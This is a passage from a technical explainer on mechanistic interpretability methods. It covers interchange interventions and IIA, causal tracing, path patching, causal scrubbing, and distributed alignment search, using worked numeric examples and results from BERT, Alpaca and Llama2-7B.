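- A set of 400 examples would be 40% of the total, but its swaps would make up only 16% of all ordered pairs.
- The researchers chose both the set and the location after seeing the results.
- One swap that should change the output is a low bar, since a set could consist mostly of examples that share the same relation.

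The training also helps explain the result, because Geiger and colleagues trained both networks to label the relations between individual phrases as well as between whole sentences. Without the phrase examples, BERT's accuracy on the test set fell to 54.5%, so BERT did not learn to compare phrases from sentence labels alone. But the BiLSTM had the same extra training and showed much less of the structure, so the training doesn't fully account for BERT's result.

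### What probes found in the same network

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes on BERT's states to predict the relation between the object noun phrases. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, whereas swaps succeeded at only a few. Selectivity showed the same pattern as accuracy. For whole phrases, there were so many combinations that the control probes did no better than chance, so selectivity was accuracy minus a constant.

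Selectivity was close to zero for negation and words such as "every" and "some", because these words have so few combinations that a control probe can memorise them all. The correction therefore removed nearly all the signal for these words, although it had almost no effect for phrases.

Swaps are better evidence that the network uses the information, but a failed swap doesn't rule this out, since another location may hold a copy. Moving a whole hidden state can also bring in unrelated information from the source that disrupts the answer. Distributed alignment search addresses this by swapping only learned directions within a state.

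### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, replaced the largest set with a simpler measure. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

IIA = matching outputs / swaps tested

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

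Their example is a network that decides whether two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two units:

- h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
- h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only (1, 1) gives a large enough sum, 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for a and h₂ for b.

Another swap uses (0, 1) as the base and takes h₁ from the source (1, 0). The algorithm has a = 1 from the source and b = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". With four base inputs, four source inputs and two units, there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of them, for an IIA of 81.25%.

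Separating the swaps by what they should do makes this score look much worse:

| Swaps | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Should change the output | 8 | 4 |
| Should not change the output | 24 | 22 |
| All | 32 | 26 |

The network passes only half of the swaps that should change its answer. Two units with no effect on the answer would pass all 24 swaps that should leave it unchanged, and so score 75%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without either this baseline or a separate score for the swaps that should change the answer.

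### Reading an imperfect score

If the IIA is 100% over all possible swaps, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. Geiger and colleagues argue that with lower scores, the higher the IIA, the more one is entitled to reason about the algorithm in place of the network. This is reasonable as a rule of thumb. But an IIA of 90% does not mean that the network follows the algorithm 90% of the time, because very different situations can produce that score:

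- The network may follow the algorithm exactly on some types of input and do something else on the rest.
- The algorithm may be right and the location slightly wrong.
- The location may also contain information that the swap should have left alone.
- The network may use another algorithm that gives the same output after most swaps.

In the network that finds the larger number, the cause was a wrong algorithm that always gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. The pattern of failures can help distinguish these cases. For example, if all failures involve sentences with "not every", the first explanation becomes more likely.

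IIA also depends on how researchers sample the swaps. They can raise it without changing the network by choosing more pairs for which the swap should leave the output unchanged. Even a perfect score usually comes from a sample, since nobody can test every pair of English sentences. A perfect score over all pairs still would not rule out other algorithms, because they can pass the same tests.

IIA also doesn't measure how wrong an output is. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one case of approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose a measure of distance between outputs, a distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a model that can add only multiples of ten. If every number, including the sum, is rounded down to a multiple of ten, the two differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and agree otherwise.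 They differ for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the largest error instead, which here would be 10. Which measure is better depends on whether occasional large errors matter.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Researchers can also use interchange interventions to train a network to implement an algorithm. In interchange intervention training (IIT), Geiger and colleagues perform a swap during training, treat the algorithm's output as the correct answer, and adjust the weights to move the network's output toward it. Both the base run and the source run use the weights below the swapped state, so those weights receive an update from each run. If the training loss reaches zero over all swaps, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In the two-unit example, a single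 training step raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing the answers to the four ordinary inputs.

"Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks" tests interchange intervention training (IIT) on images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The network must name one of the other three digits, and the top-left digit determines which one. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, to test whether the network can apply the rule to new combinations. The algorithm that the network is trained to match has one variable for each of the four digits.

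| Training method | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from its quarter's state | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Also training on images with swapped quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT, but only swapping states between matching quarters | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| IIT and also predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Training the network to make each digit readable did not help, which fits the earlier point that a network may not use information that a probe can find. IIT helped only if the swaps could move a state from one quarter to another, for example a 2 from the bottom left to the top right. Such swaps supply the combinations missing from the training images. Pasting together pieces of images supplies much the same combinations and worked nearly as well, so most of the gain probably comes from seeing these combinations in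 some form rather than from working with internal states.

On MQNLI, BERT trained on recombined sentences answered almost every question correctly but had a very low IIA, which shows that a network can perform well without following the proposed algorithm at the chosen location. IIT gave close to 100% on both accuracy and IIA when Geiger and colleagues placed the intermediate result in layer 6 or later.

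On a navigation task, IIT produced large gains when commands combined familiar properties in new ways, but helped much less with new directions and longer routes. For objects of a new size, the share of exactly correct action sequences rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. For new directions, it rose from 0% to 0.3%, or to 14.7% when the network also learned to predict the intermediate results.

### Networks with known answers

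Methods for finding a network's mechanism are hard to check because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained network. Tracr can turn a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used a form of IIT to make more realistic test cases.

Ordinary IIT is not enough, because it never swaps the parts of the network that the alignment leaves out. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds three units, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. The alignment includes only A. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the algorithm's output for x = 4. B and C always cancel in these tests, so the IIA is 100%. But swapping B alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A search method that reported B as part of the mechanism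 would therefore be right, even though the supposed answer key lists only A.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for when swapping a part outside the alignment changes the output, and called the method Strict IIT. They trained the main 16 models until swaps inside and outside the alignment gave the right output every time on held-out data. In models trained with ordinary IIT, some parts outside the alignment still had large effects.

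The collection contains 86 small transformers. The mechanisms of 85 come from Tracr programs, and the last model follows a simplified version of the mechanism for the John and Mary task. Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 models to compare five methods that automatically search for the components behind a behaviour. One of them, ACDC, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on models whose mechanisms were not known for certain, had given a much less clear result.

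The known answers also have limits. The penalty applies only to inputs from the training task, so the unused parts may affect the output on other inputs. They may also add a constant to the output, which swapping their values between inputs would not reveal. Each of these networks performs only one task, while a large language model uses the same components for many. A search method that does well on these networks may still fail on larger models, though one that does badly is unlikely to be reliable there.

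## Causal tracing and causal scrubbing stated as claims of abstraction

Causal tracing and interchange interventions both copy a state from one run of a network into another. But causal tracing doesn't start from an algorithm, and it measures how much probability is recovered rather than whether the output matches a prediction. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of Geiger and colleagues' theory, connects the two by treating mediation analysis as a test of a causal model with only three variables.

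### Mediation as a chain

An example network takes three digits, x, y and z, and has two units, u = x + y and v = u + z. Its output is u + v. On (1, 2, 3), u is 3, v is 6 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), u is 9, v is 15 and the output is 24.

Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) therefore has a total effect of 15. Running the network on (1, 2, 3) with u forced to 9 gives v = 12 and an output of 21, so the indirect effect through u is 12. The remaining 3 comes from z, which reaches the output through v without passing through u.

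We can reduce the network to a model with three variables: the input, one chosen state and the output. Geiger and colleagues show that this model is always an abstraction of the network, so we only need to determine which links it contains. If the indirect effect equals the total effect, the model is a chain, input → state → output. Otherwise, it also needs a direct link from the input to the output. The direct link is necessary when the state is u alone, but not when it is u and v together, because setting them to 9 and 15 gives the full 24.

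The answer also depends on which inputs we compare. If only x and y vary, u carries the whole effect. Changing the input to (4, 5, 3) gives 21, and so does setting u to 9. Causal tracing is restricted in the same way. Its noise affects only the subject and leaves "is in downtown" intact, so it tests the chain from the subject to the answer with the relation held fixed.

### How far the chain holds in GPT-2 XL

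In Meng and colleagues' traces, restoring the state with the largest average effect recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points that the noise removed, or 47%. The chain from subject to that state to answer therefore accounts for only part of the effect, and a three-variable model of recall still needs a direct link from subject to answer.

An average of 47% could mean that the state carries about half the effect for every fact, or all of it for some facts and none for others. Part of the shortfall comes from differences between facts, since the share rises to about 59% when the best state at the last subject token is chosen separately for each prompt. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses the same problem for interchange intervention accuracy by looking for subsets of inputs on which every swap gives the predicted result.

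A complete chain can also be uninformative, as it is for the last-layer state at the last position, which always carries the whole effect.

The noise also makes causal tracing harder to state as a claim of abstraction. In an interchange intervention, the algorithm gives an output for both the base input and the source input. In causal tracing, the restored state comes from a real prompt, but the run that receives it starts from a scrambled name that corresponds to no text, so an algorithm that looks up a landmark's city has no value for that name. Geiger and colleagues therefore class the noise with ablations such as zeroing, and represent an ablation by a variable that records only whether the researcher damaged the state. Such a model can show whether the network uses some information, but it has no variable for the information itself.

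If the researcher uses another subject instead of noise, the algorithm gives a prediction for every run. Moving the state from the Space Needle prompt into the Colosseum prompt should change the output from "Rome" to "Seattle". The researcher can also test whether the state identifies the landmark or holds only its city. Both possibilities lead to the same predictions on prompts about location, but on "The Colosseum was designed by", only a state that identifies the Space Needle could lead the model to name its architect.

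### Replacing a state along one route

Forcing u to 9 changes what the output receives by two routes, directly from u and through v. An ordinary patch can't separate them. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for pairs of attention heads, changes the state on one route and leaves it alone on the other:

- On the direct route, the output receives u = 9 while v keeps its old value of 6, which gives 15.
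- On the route through v, v becomes 9 + 3 = 12 while the output still receives u = 3 directly, which also gives 15.

Each route carries 6 of the 12 units. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to any set of routes. In that paper, a hypothesis is a list of the routes that matter. The test expands the network into a tree, so that each route gets its own copy of the input, then feeds the original input to the listed routes and a different one to all the others. If the list is complete, the output should not change.

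They measure failure by the average unexplained effect, the mean distance between the original output and the patched one. Dividing it by the average total effect and subtracting the result from 1 gives the proportion explained. Suppose the list omits z's route. With (1, 2, 3) as the original input and (4, 5, 6) as the other, the output is 3 + (3 + 6) = 12 instead of 9. The unexplained effect is 3 out of a total effect of 15, so the hypothesis explains 80% on this pair.

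Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method on induction, the tendency of a language model to repeat a continuation from earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. An "induction head" in a later layer then attends to a position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

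The test used a two-layer transformer without MLPs and 100,000 text samples. A score of 0% means the hypothesis does as badly as one claiming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means the loss (prediction error) on every token is the same as the original model's. The refined hypothesis adds routes on which any first-layer head passes on the relevant token.

| What the hypothesis covers | Standard explanation | Refined version |
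|---|---|---|
| What the induction heads copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| What they look for | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| What they match it against | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

So the standard explanation accounts for little more than a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary text. Matching barely improved because the refined version also excluded every token earlier than the previous one, and the heads apparently use some of those earlier tokens.

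### Resampling everything a hypothesis allows

A list of routes does not specify what the network computes along them. Causal scrubbing, an earlier method also from Redwood Research, requires hypotheses to specify this, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes path patching as a simplification that drops the requirement. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis consists of a small computational graph and a map from its nodes to parts of the network. Anything the map leaves out counts as irrelevant.

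The test replaces every activation that the hypothesis allows one to replace. Irrelevant parts get their values from random inputs. A part that supposedly holds some quantity gets its value from a random input on which that quantity is the same. For the digit network, take the correct hypothesis that u holds x + y and v holds x + y + z, with (1, 2, 3) as the original input:

1. For the u that feeds the output directly, choose any input with x + y = 3, such as (3, 0, 8). This gives u = 3.
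2. For v, choose any input with x + y + z = 6, such as (0, 4, 2). Don't copy v from it, but rebuild v from further replacements.
3. For the u inside v, choose an input with x + y = 4, such as (1, 3, 7). For z, choose one with z = 2, such as (9, 9, 2). This gives v = 4 + 2 = 6.
4. The output is 3 + 6 = 9, as before.

If the hypothesis were that u holds only x, step 1 could have used (1, 7, 0), which gives u = 8 and changes the output to 14.

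Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with values from other inputs, rather than with zeros, averages or noise, because this matches the claim being tested. Calling a part irrelevant means that it carries no useful information about this particular input, but the network may still rely on the part having its usual range of values. Redwood also objects that the noise in causal tracing may have no effect where activations are much larger than the noise.

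One of the networks tested with causal scrubbing decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and for an opening one at the start, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Scrubbing preserved 88% of performance when the hypothesis also described how the first two heads get their information, and 84% when it instead described how the third head does. With both descriptions, it preserved 72%, and a single test could combine up to 51 different inputs. More detailed hypotheses face a harder test because they permit more replacements.

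On induction, a simple hypothesis preserved 35% of performance and a refined one preserved 86%. These figures aren't comparable with the path-patching results because they come from text selected to make induction useful and are based on average losses instead of the change on each token.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that the group had given up interpretability research partly because of the low scores. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Someone pointed out in reply that the method had confirmed explanations of some toy models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

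### Which false hypotheses pass

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) separates claims that a component affects behaviour from claims that a simpler model reproduces the network's causal behaviour. Causal tracing and path patching test a component's effects, interchange interventions test the simpler model's fidelity, and causal scrubbing lies near the boundary between the two kinds of test.

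| Method | Hypothesis | What the researcher replaces | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One state carries the subject's effect | That state, in a noisy run | Recovery of the correct answer |
| Path patching | Certain routes matter | The input on all other routes | Change in output, input by input |
| Causal scrubbing | Certain parts hold certain quantities, and the rest is irrelevant | Everything the hypothesis allows | Average performance |
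| Interchange interventions | The network implements an algorithm under an alignment | Aligned states, with values from any source input | Share of outputs that match the algorithm's |

Five false claims about the digit network show the consequences. In the last row, the network has an extra unit, w = x, whose weight in the output is zero.

| False claim | Path patching | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
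|---|---|---|---|
| u holds only x, and v makes up the difference | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The last step multiplies u by v | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| u and v each store all three digits, and the last step computes the answer from v | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| u holds x + y, the output is 2u + z, and v plays no part | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| w records whether z is even, and the output ignores it | Passes | Passes | Passes |

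Path patching accepts any claim that lists the right routes. Causal scrubbing accepts the multiplication claim because it uses the hypothesis only to choose replacement inputs and never computes its output. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the network's on ordinary inputs would catch that error, since 3 × 6 is not 9. This comparison would miss the false claim that both units store all three digits, because that algorithm's answers are right. Scrubbing also misses it if the hypothesis lists every connection, because only (1, 2, 3) itself matches (1, 2, 3) on all three digits, so the test never changes anything. An interchange intervention on u exposes the error. If the claim were true, replacing u with its value from (4, 5, 6) would leave the output at 9, but the network gives 21.

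The claim that v plays no part passes the interchange test when the alignment includes only u, because no swap changes v directly. Scrubbing replaces v with its value on a random input. If that input is (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 3 + 15 = 18.

Causal scrubbing can still miss some parts that look irrelevant. In Gupta and colleagues' example, two units outside the alignment, x and −x, always cancel in ordinary runs. By default, both causal scrubbing and path patching give all the unimportant inputs to a step the same random replacement, so they still cancel. Sampling a separate replacement for each unit would reveal them.

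Averaging can also hide errors. If scrubbing changes the losses on two inputs from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1, the average stays at 2, although the behaviour changed on both. Redwood Research's post describes a related case, where a model has parts that suppress the right answer, like the head that suppresses the correct name in the John and Mary task. Scrubbing those parts improves performance, which can offset the drop caused by mistakes elsewhere in the hypothesis. To fix this, the post proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific wherever that changes the result most.

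Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It needs other inputs with exactly the same value, and these may not exist when the value is a long sentence or a continuous quantity. The computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because every route needs its own copy.

Neither causal scrubbing nor the method called locally consistent abstractions is simply stricter than the other, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks scrubbing as the most permissive standard, full causal abstraction as the strictest, and locally consistent abstractions in between. The local method translates network states into the algorithm's variables and checks one step of the computation at a time. Suppose a network computes x + y in two separate units and outputs their average, but a hypothesis mentions only one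 of them. In ordinary runs the output equals that unit's value, so the local check can pass. Scrubbing replaces the other unit's value with one from a different input. If the original sum is 3 and the replacement is 9, the output becomes 6 instead of 3, and the hypothesis fails. Conversely, the claim that u stores all three digits passes scrubbing but fails the local check, because the digits can't be recovered from their partial sum.

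A score also depends on how many variables the researcher swaps at once. In one of Asiaee's examples, the researcher swaps each variable in the simpler model independently with some probability. With ten variables, a probability of 0.1 means one swap on average and a probability of 0.5 means five, which is a much harder test of the same abstraction. Scores also have sampling error. By the simplest bound in the paper, estimating an accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 random swaps, and the researcher must fix that number in advance.

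The claim about w passes every test that looks only at outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds checks of the intermediate steps. It requires one function that translates activations into the explanation's values and another that translates back. It then checks whether each translated step agrees with the explanation, and whether the network still gives the same output when a step of the explanation replaces the network's own. The claim about w fails because w equals x, which carries no information about whether z is even.

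Both checks cover single steps and the whole computation up to each point, since small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the full sequence could be wrong on as many as 50%. The function that reads values out of activations is much like a probe, so the replacement checks are needed to show that the network uses those values. For these checks, the researcher must construct activations from the explanation's values, whereas interchange interventions copy activations from another run.

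## Distributed alignment search: finding variables spread over many neurons

The interchange interventions described so far replace individual neurons (single entries in a hidden state) or whole hidden states. Replacing individual neurons works only if each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. Training does not force this arrangement. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so it can use a weighted sum of a thousand neurons as easily as one neuron.

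### Two variables in two neurons

Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2

n₂ = (a − b)/√2

The base input has a = 1 and b = 0, and the source input has a = 0 and b = 1. Copying only the value of a from the source into the base should give a = 0 and b = 0.

| What comes from the source | Neurons afterwards | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
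| n₁ | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| n₂ | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| The first coordinate after rotating the axes by 45° | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Swapping n₁ has no effect because both inputs give it the same value. Swapping n₂ changes both variables. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the new coordinates are (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = a and (n₂ − n₁)/√2 = −b. We can then change a alone by replacing the first coordinate and rotating back. Someone who swapped only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of a.

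*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this changes the verdict on an algorithm. A network decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, adds the two resulting neurons, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. It is right on all four possible pairs. But copying the first neuron from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54 and the output "false", whereas the same swap in the algorithm gives "true". If we undo the rotation before the swap and reapply it afterwards, the sum is 1.88 and the outputs agree. The IIA is then 100%.

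### Learning which directions to swap

In these examples we know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a hidden state in the network, and a number k of directions that the variable may occupy. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and make the swap in the algorithm to get the answer the network should give.
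2. Run the network on both inputs and replace part of the base's state with the corresponding part of the source's (the distributed interchange intervention).
3. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's answer.
4. Adjust the directions to reduce this error, and repeat with new pairs. The weights of the network stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

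Let Q be a matrix whose k rows are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The intervention is

h_new = h_base + Qᵀ(Q h_source − Q h_base)

Multiplying a state by Q gives its coordinates along the chosen directions, and multiplying by Qᵀ turns coordinates back into a state. The formula replaces the base's coordinates along these directions with the source's and does not change the part of the base state at right angles to them. In the two-neuron example, Q has the single row (0.71, 0.71). The base's coordinate is 1 and the source's is 0, so h_new = (0.71, 0.71) + (0 − 1)(0.71, 0.71) = (0, 0), as in the table.

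The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log P(the algorithm's answer, after the intervention)

Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss to train a network to implement an algorithm, but DAS uses it only to find an alignment.

To align several variables at once, DAS learns one orthogonal rotation of the whole state and gives each variable its own block of rotated coordinates. Each block can then take its values from a different source input.

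Searching over groups of neurons quickly becomes impractical because there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. DAS replaces that search with a few minutes of training. Training can stop at a local optimum, so Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation three times from different starting points and reported the best result.

### Equality and entailment

They first tested DAS on the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. This time they trained an ordinary three-layer network instead of building one by hand, and it got every test example right. The table gives IIAs for its first layer. Guessing would give an IIA of 50%.

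| Intermediate values in the proposed algorithm | DAS, best setting | Neurons closest to the DAS solution | Best window of adjacent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 46% | 50% |

All three algorithms solve the task, but only the ones that compare objects within a pair describe this network's first layer. DAS scores much higher than neurons, though the last column understates how well neurons can score because the search tried only a small set of windows. For the first algorithm, the neurons closest to the DAS solution scored higher than that column shows.

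These IIAs were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation. That matters little here, because there were 640,000 training examples and the largest rotation matrix has only 32 × 32 entries. In the third layer, every IIA was close to 50%, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer.

A subspace that seems to encode whether the first pair matches could instead contain the two objects, with later layers comparing them. To test this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of the first object. The IIA was 51%, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison rather than the objects.

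The same test gave the opposite result for a language task. Each example has two sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. Someone in a taxi is in a car, so the first sentence implies the second. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm determines how the two words are related, checks for negation, and reverses the relation if it finds any.

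Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then applied DAS to the state at the position from which BERT produces its answer. In layer 9, they reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with both variables, whereas the neurons closest to the solution reached 51%. BERT's states have 768 entries, so the rotation matrix has about 590,000 entries. With 24,000 examples, DAS has far more room to overfit here than in the equality task.

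Inside the subspace for the relation between the words, they found a smaller subspace for the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 98%. They conclude that the apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" holding two words. Swapping it carries "taxi" and "car" into the other run, and later layers can then compute the relation. The original swaps could not distinguish storing the relation from storing both words, because both lead to the same answers. The second test has only two possible answers, so it cannot show that the subspace distinguishes every word from every other.

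### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the researcher chooses the size k. For a state with 1,024 entries, k could be anything from 1 to 1,024, and a researcher who tries only a few sizes may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

It gives each variable a lower and an upper boundary among the rotated coordinates, and swaps coordinate i by the proportion

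M_i = sigmoid((i − lower)/β) × sigmoid((upper − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The new value of each coordinate is (1 − M_i) times the base's value plus M_i times the source's. If the boundaries are 0 and 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 takes 64% of its value from the source and coordinate 4 takes 26%. With β = 0.1, the proportions are almost exactly 100% and 0%. Training starts with a high β, so that gradient descent can move the boundaries, and gradually lowers it. In the final evaluation, every proportion is 0 or 1.

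### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. They told it to say "yes" only if a price was between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which would always give the right answer:

| Algorithm | Intermediate values | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
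|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits | 72% | about 60% |

Swaps can distinguish these algorithms, which give the same answers to ordinary questions. Suppose the base question is whether $5 is between $2 and $6, and the source question is whether $3 is between $4 and $8. If the network stores whether the price is above the lower limit, swapping in the source's value should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If it stores the midpoint, the swap moves the midpoint from $4 to $6. The answer should stay "yes", because the price is $1 from the new midpoint and the range extends $2 either way. Swapping the limits should also leave the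 answer at "yes", since $5 is between $4 and $8.

The two boundary algorithms do clearly better, beating a random rotation by 36 to 40 points, while the other two beat it by only about 10. The left-boundary algorithm is compatible with the one that uses both boundaries, because a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. Each figure is the highest over many layers and positions, which favours all four algorithms to some extent.

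The boundary variables were easiest to swap around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price. Swapping them had weaker effects at the next few tokens and strong effects again at the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the checks soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the last position. Where the method found a variable, it needed only 5% to 10% of the rotated coordinates.

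A rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so a high IIA might reflect the flexibility of the method. Wu and colleagues therefore tested their alignments under changed conditions:

- They trained a rotation for the left-boundary algorithm on the range from $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second.
- They added irrelevant text before the instructions. The highest IIA for the algorithm with both boundaries fell from 86% to 83%.
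- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The highest IIA was again 83%, although the alignment transferred poorly in the top layers at the last position, where the model prepares the actual word.

They also tried the method on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. The method had found directions that made "yes" or "no" more likely, and it could also find directions for "dog" and "give". But the alignment learned on the random network scored 0% in all the changed conditions and on a second random network. Geiger and colleagues similarly found that, on the equality task, DAS could not raise the IIA of small random networks but did raise it when the hidden layers were far larger than the input. A high IIA on the training task is therefore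 weaker evidence in a large network, and the transfer tests provide most of the support for the result on Alpaca.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the IIA for both boundaries was still 71%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. This result is harder to interpret, though, because there are only two proper answers. If the model wrongly says "no" and the swap should change the right answer from "yes" to "no", a swap that has no effect still counts as a success.

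### Changing a city's country and nothing else

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned the method to facts. The state at the end of a subject's name supplies many attributes, as the enrichment account of recall requires. Their benchmark, also called RAVEL, tests whether a researcher can change one attribute in that state without disturbing the others. Suppose the base prompts are about Paris, the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", and the swap is supposed to affect only the country:

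| Question about Paris | Required answer after the swap | Score it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Japan | Cause |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Iso |
| Which language do people speak? | French | Iso |

Cause is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. Iso (for "isolation") is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. An intervention that did nothing would have an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0, so its Disentangle score would be about 50.

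RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B and included only names and prompts for which the model usually answered correctly. They always intervened at the last token of the name, and tested each method both on names left out of its training and on new wordings of the questions.

The loss in ordinary DAS measures only the change in the target attribute, so it doesn't penalize changes to other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds the average loss on prompts where the answer should stay the same. For comparison, they trained a mask that selects individual neurons to swap, using the same two kinds of loss but no rotation.

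Huang and colleagues also tested methods that are fitted without examples of what a swap should do. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each state as a combination of a few "features", here chosen from 16,384, and then reconstructs the state from them. Because neither method labels what it finds, they used a classifier to pick the directions or features that predict each attribute.

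| Method | New names | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions used by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS scores 4 to 12 points higher than selected neurons. Both learn from swaps, so the difference shows how much the rotation helps. The sparse autoencoder did no better than leaving the model unchanged. However, this autoencoder learned from only 100,000 sentences per entity type, and its imperfect reconstruction of states adds some error to each swap.

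Even the best scores are modest compared with a baseline of 50, and the average doesn't show the trade-off between Cause and Iso. For new cities, DAS had a Cause of 73.0 and an Iso of 51.3, while multi-task DAS had 57.1 and 89.8. Multi-task training made the swaps much less likely to change other attributes, but also less likely to change the intended one. On verbs it had not seen, multi-task DAS changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases, and its overall score was 49.5, compared with 51.8 for ordinary DAS.

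The probe results show again that an attribute can be easy to read but hard to change without changing others. Linear probes in layer 7 identified every attribute almost perfectly for cities they had seen in training. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the directions that a probe uses for a city's country, the country changed in 84.7% of cases, while the other attributes stayed the same in only 22.4%.

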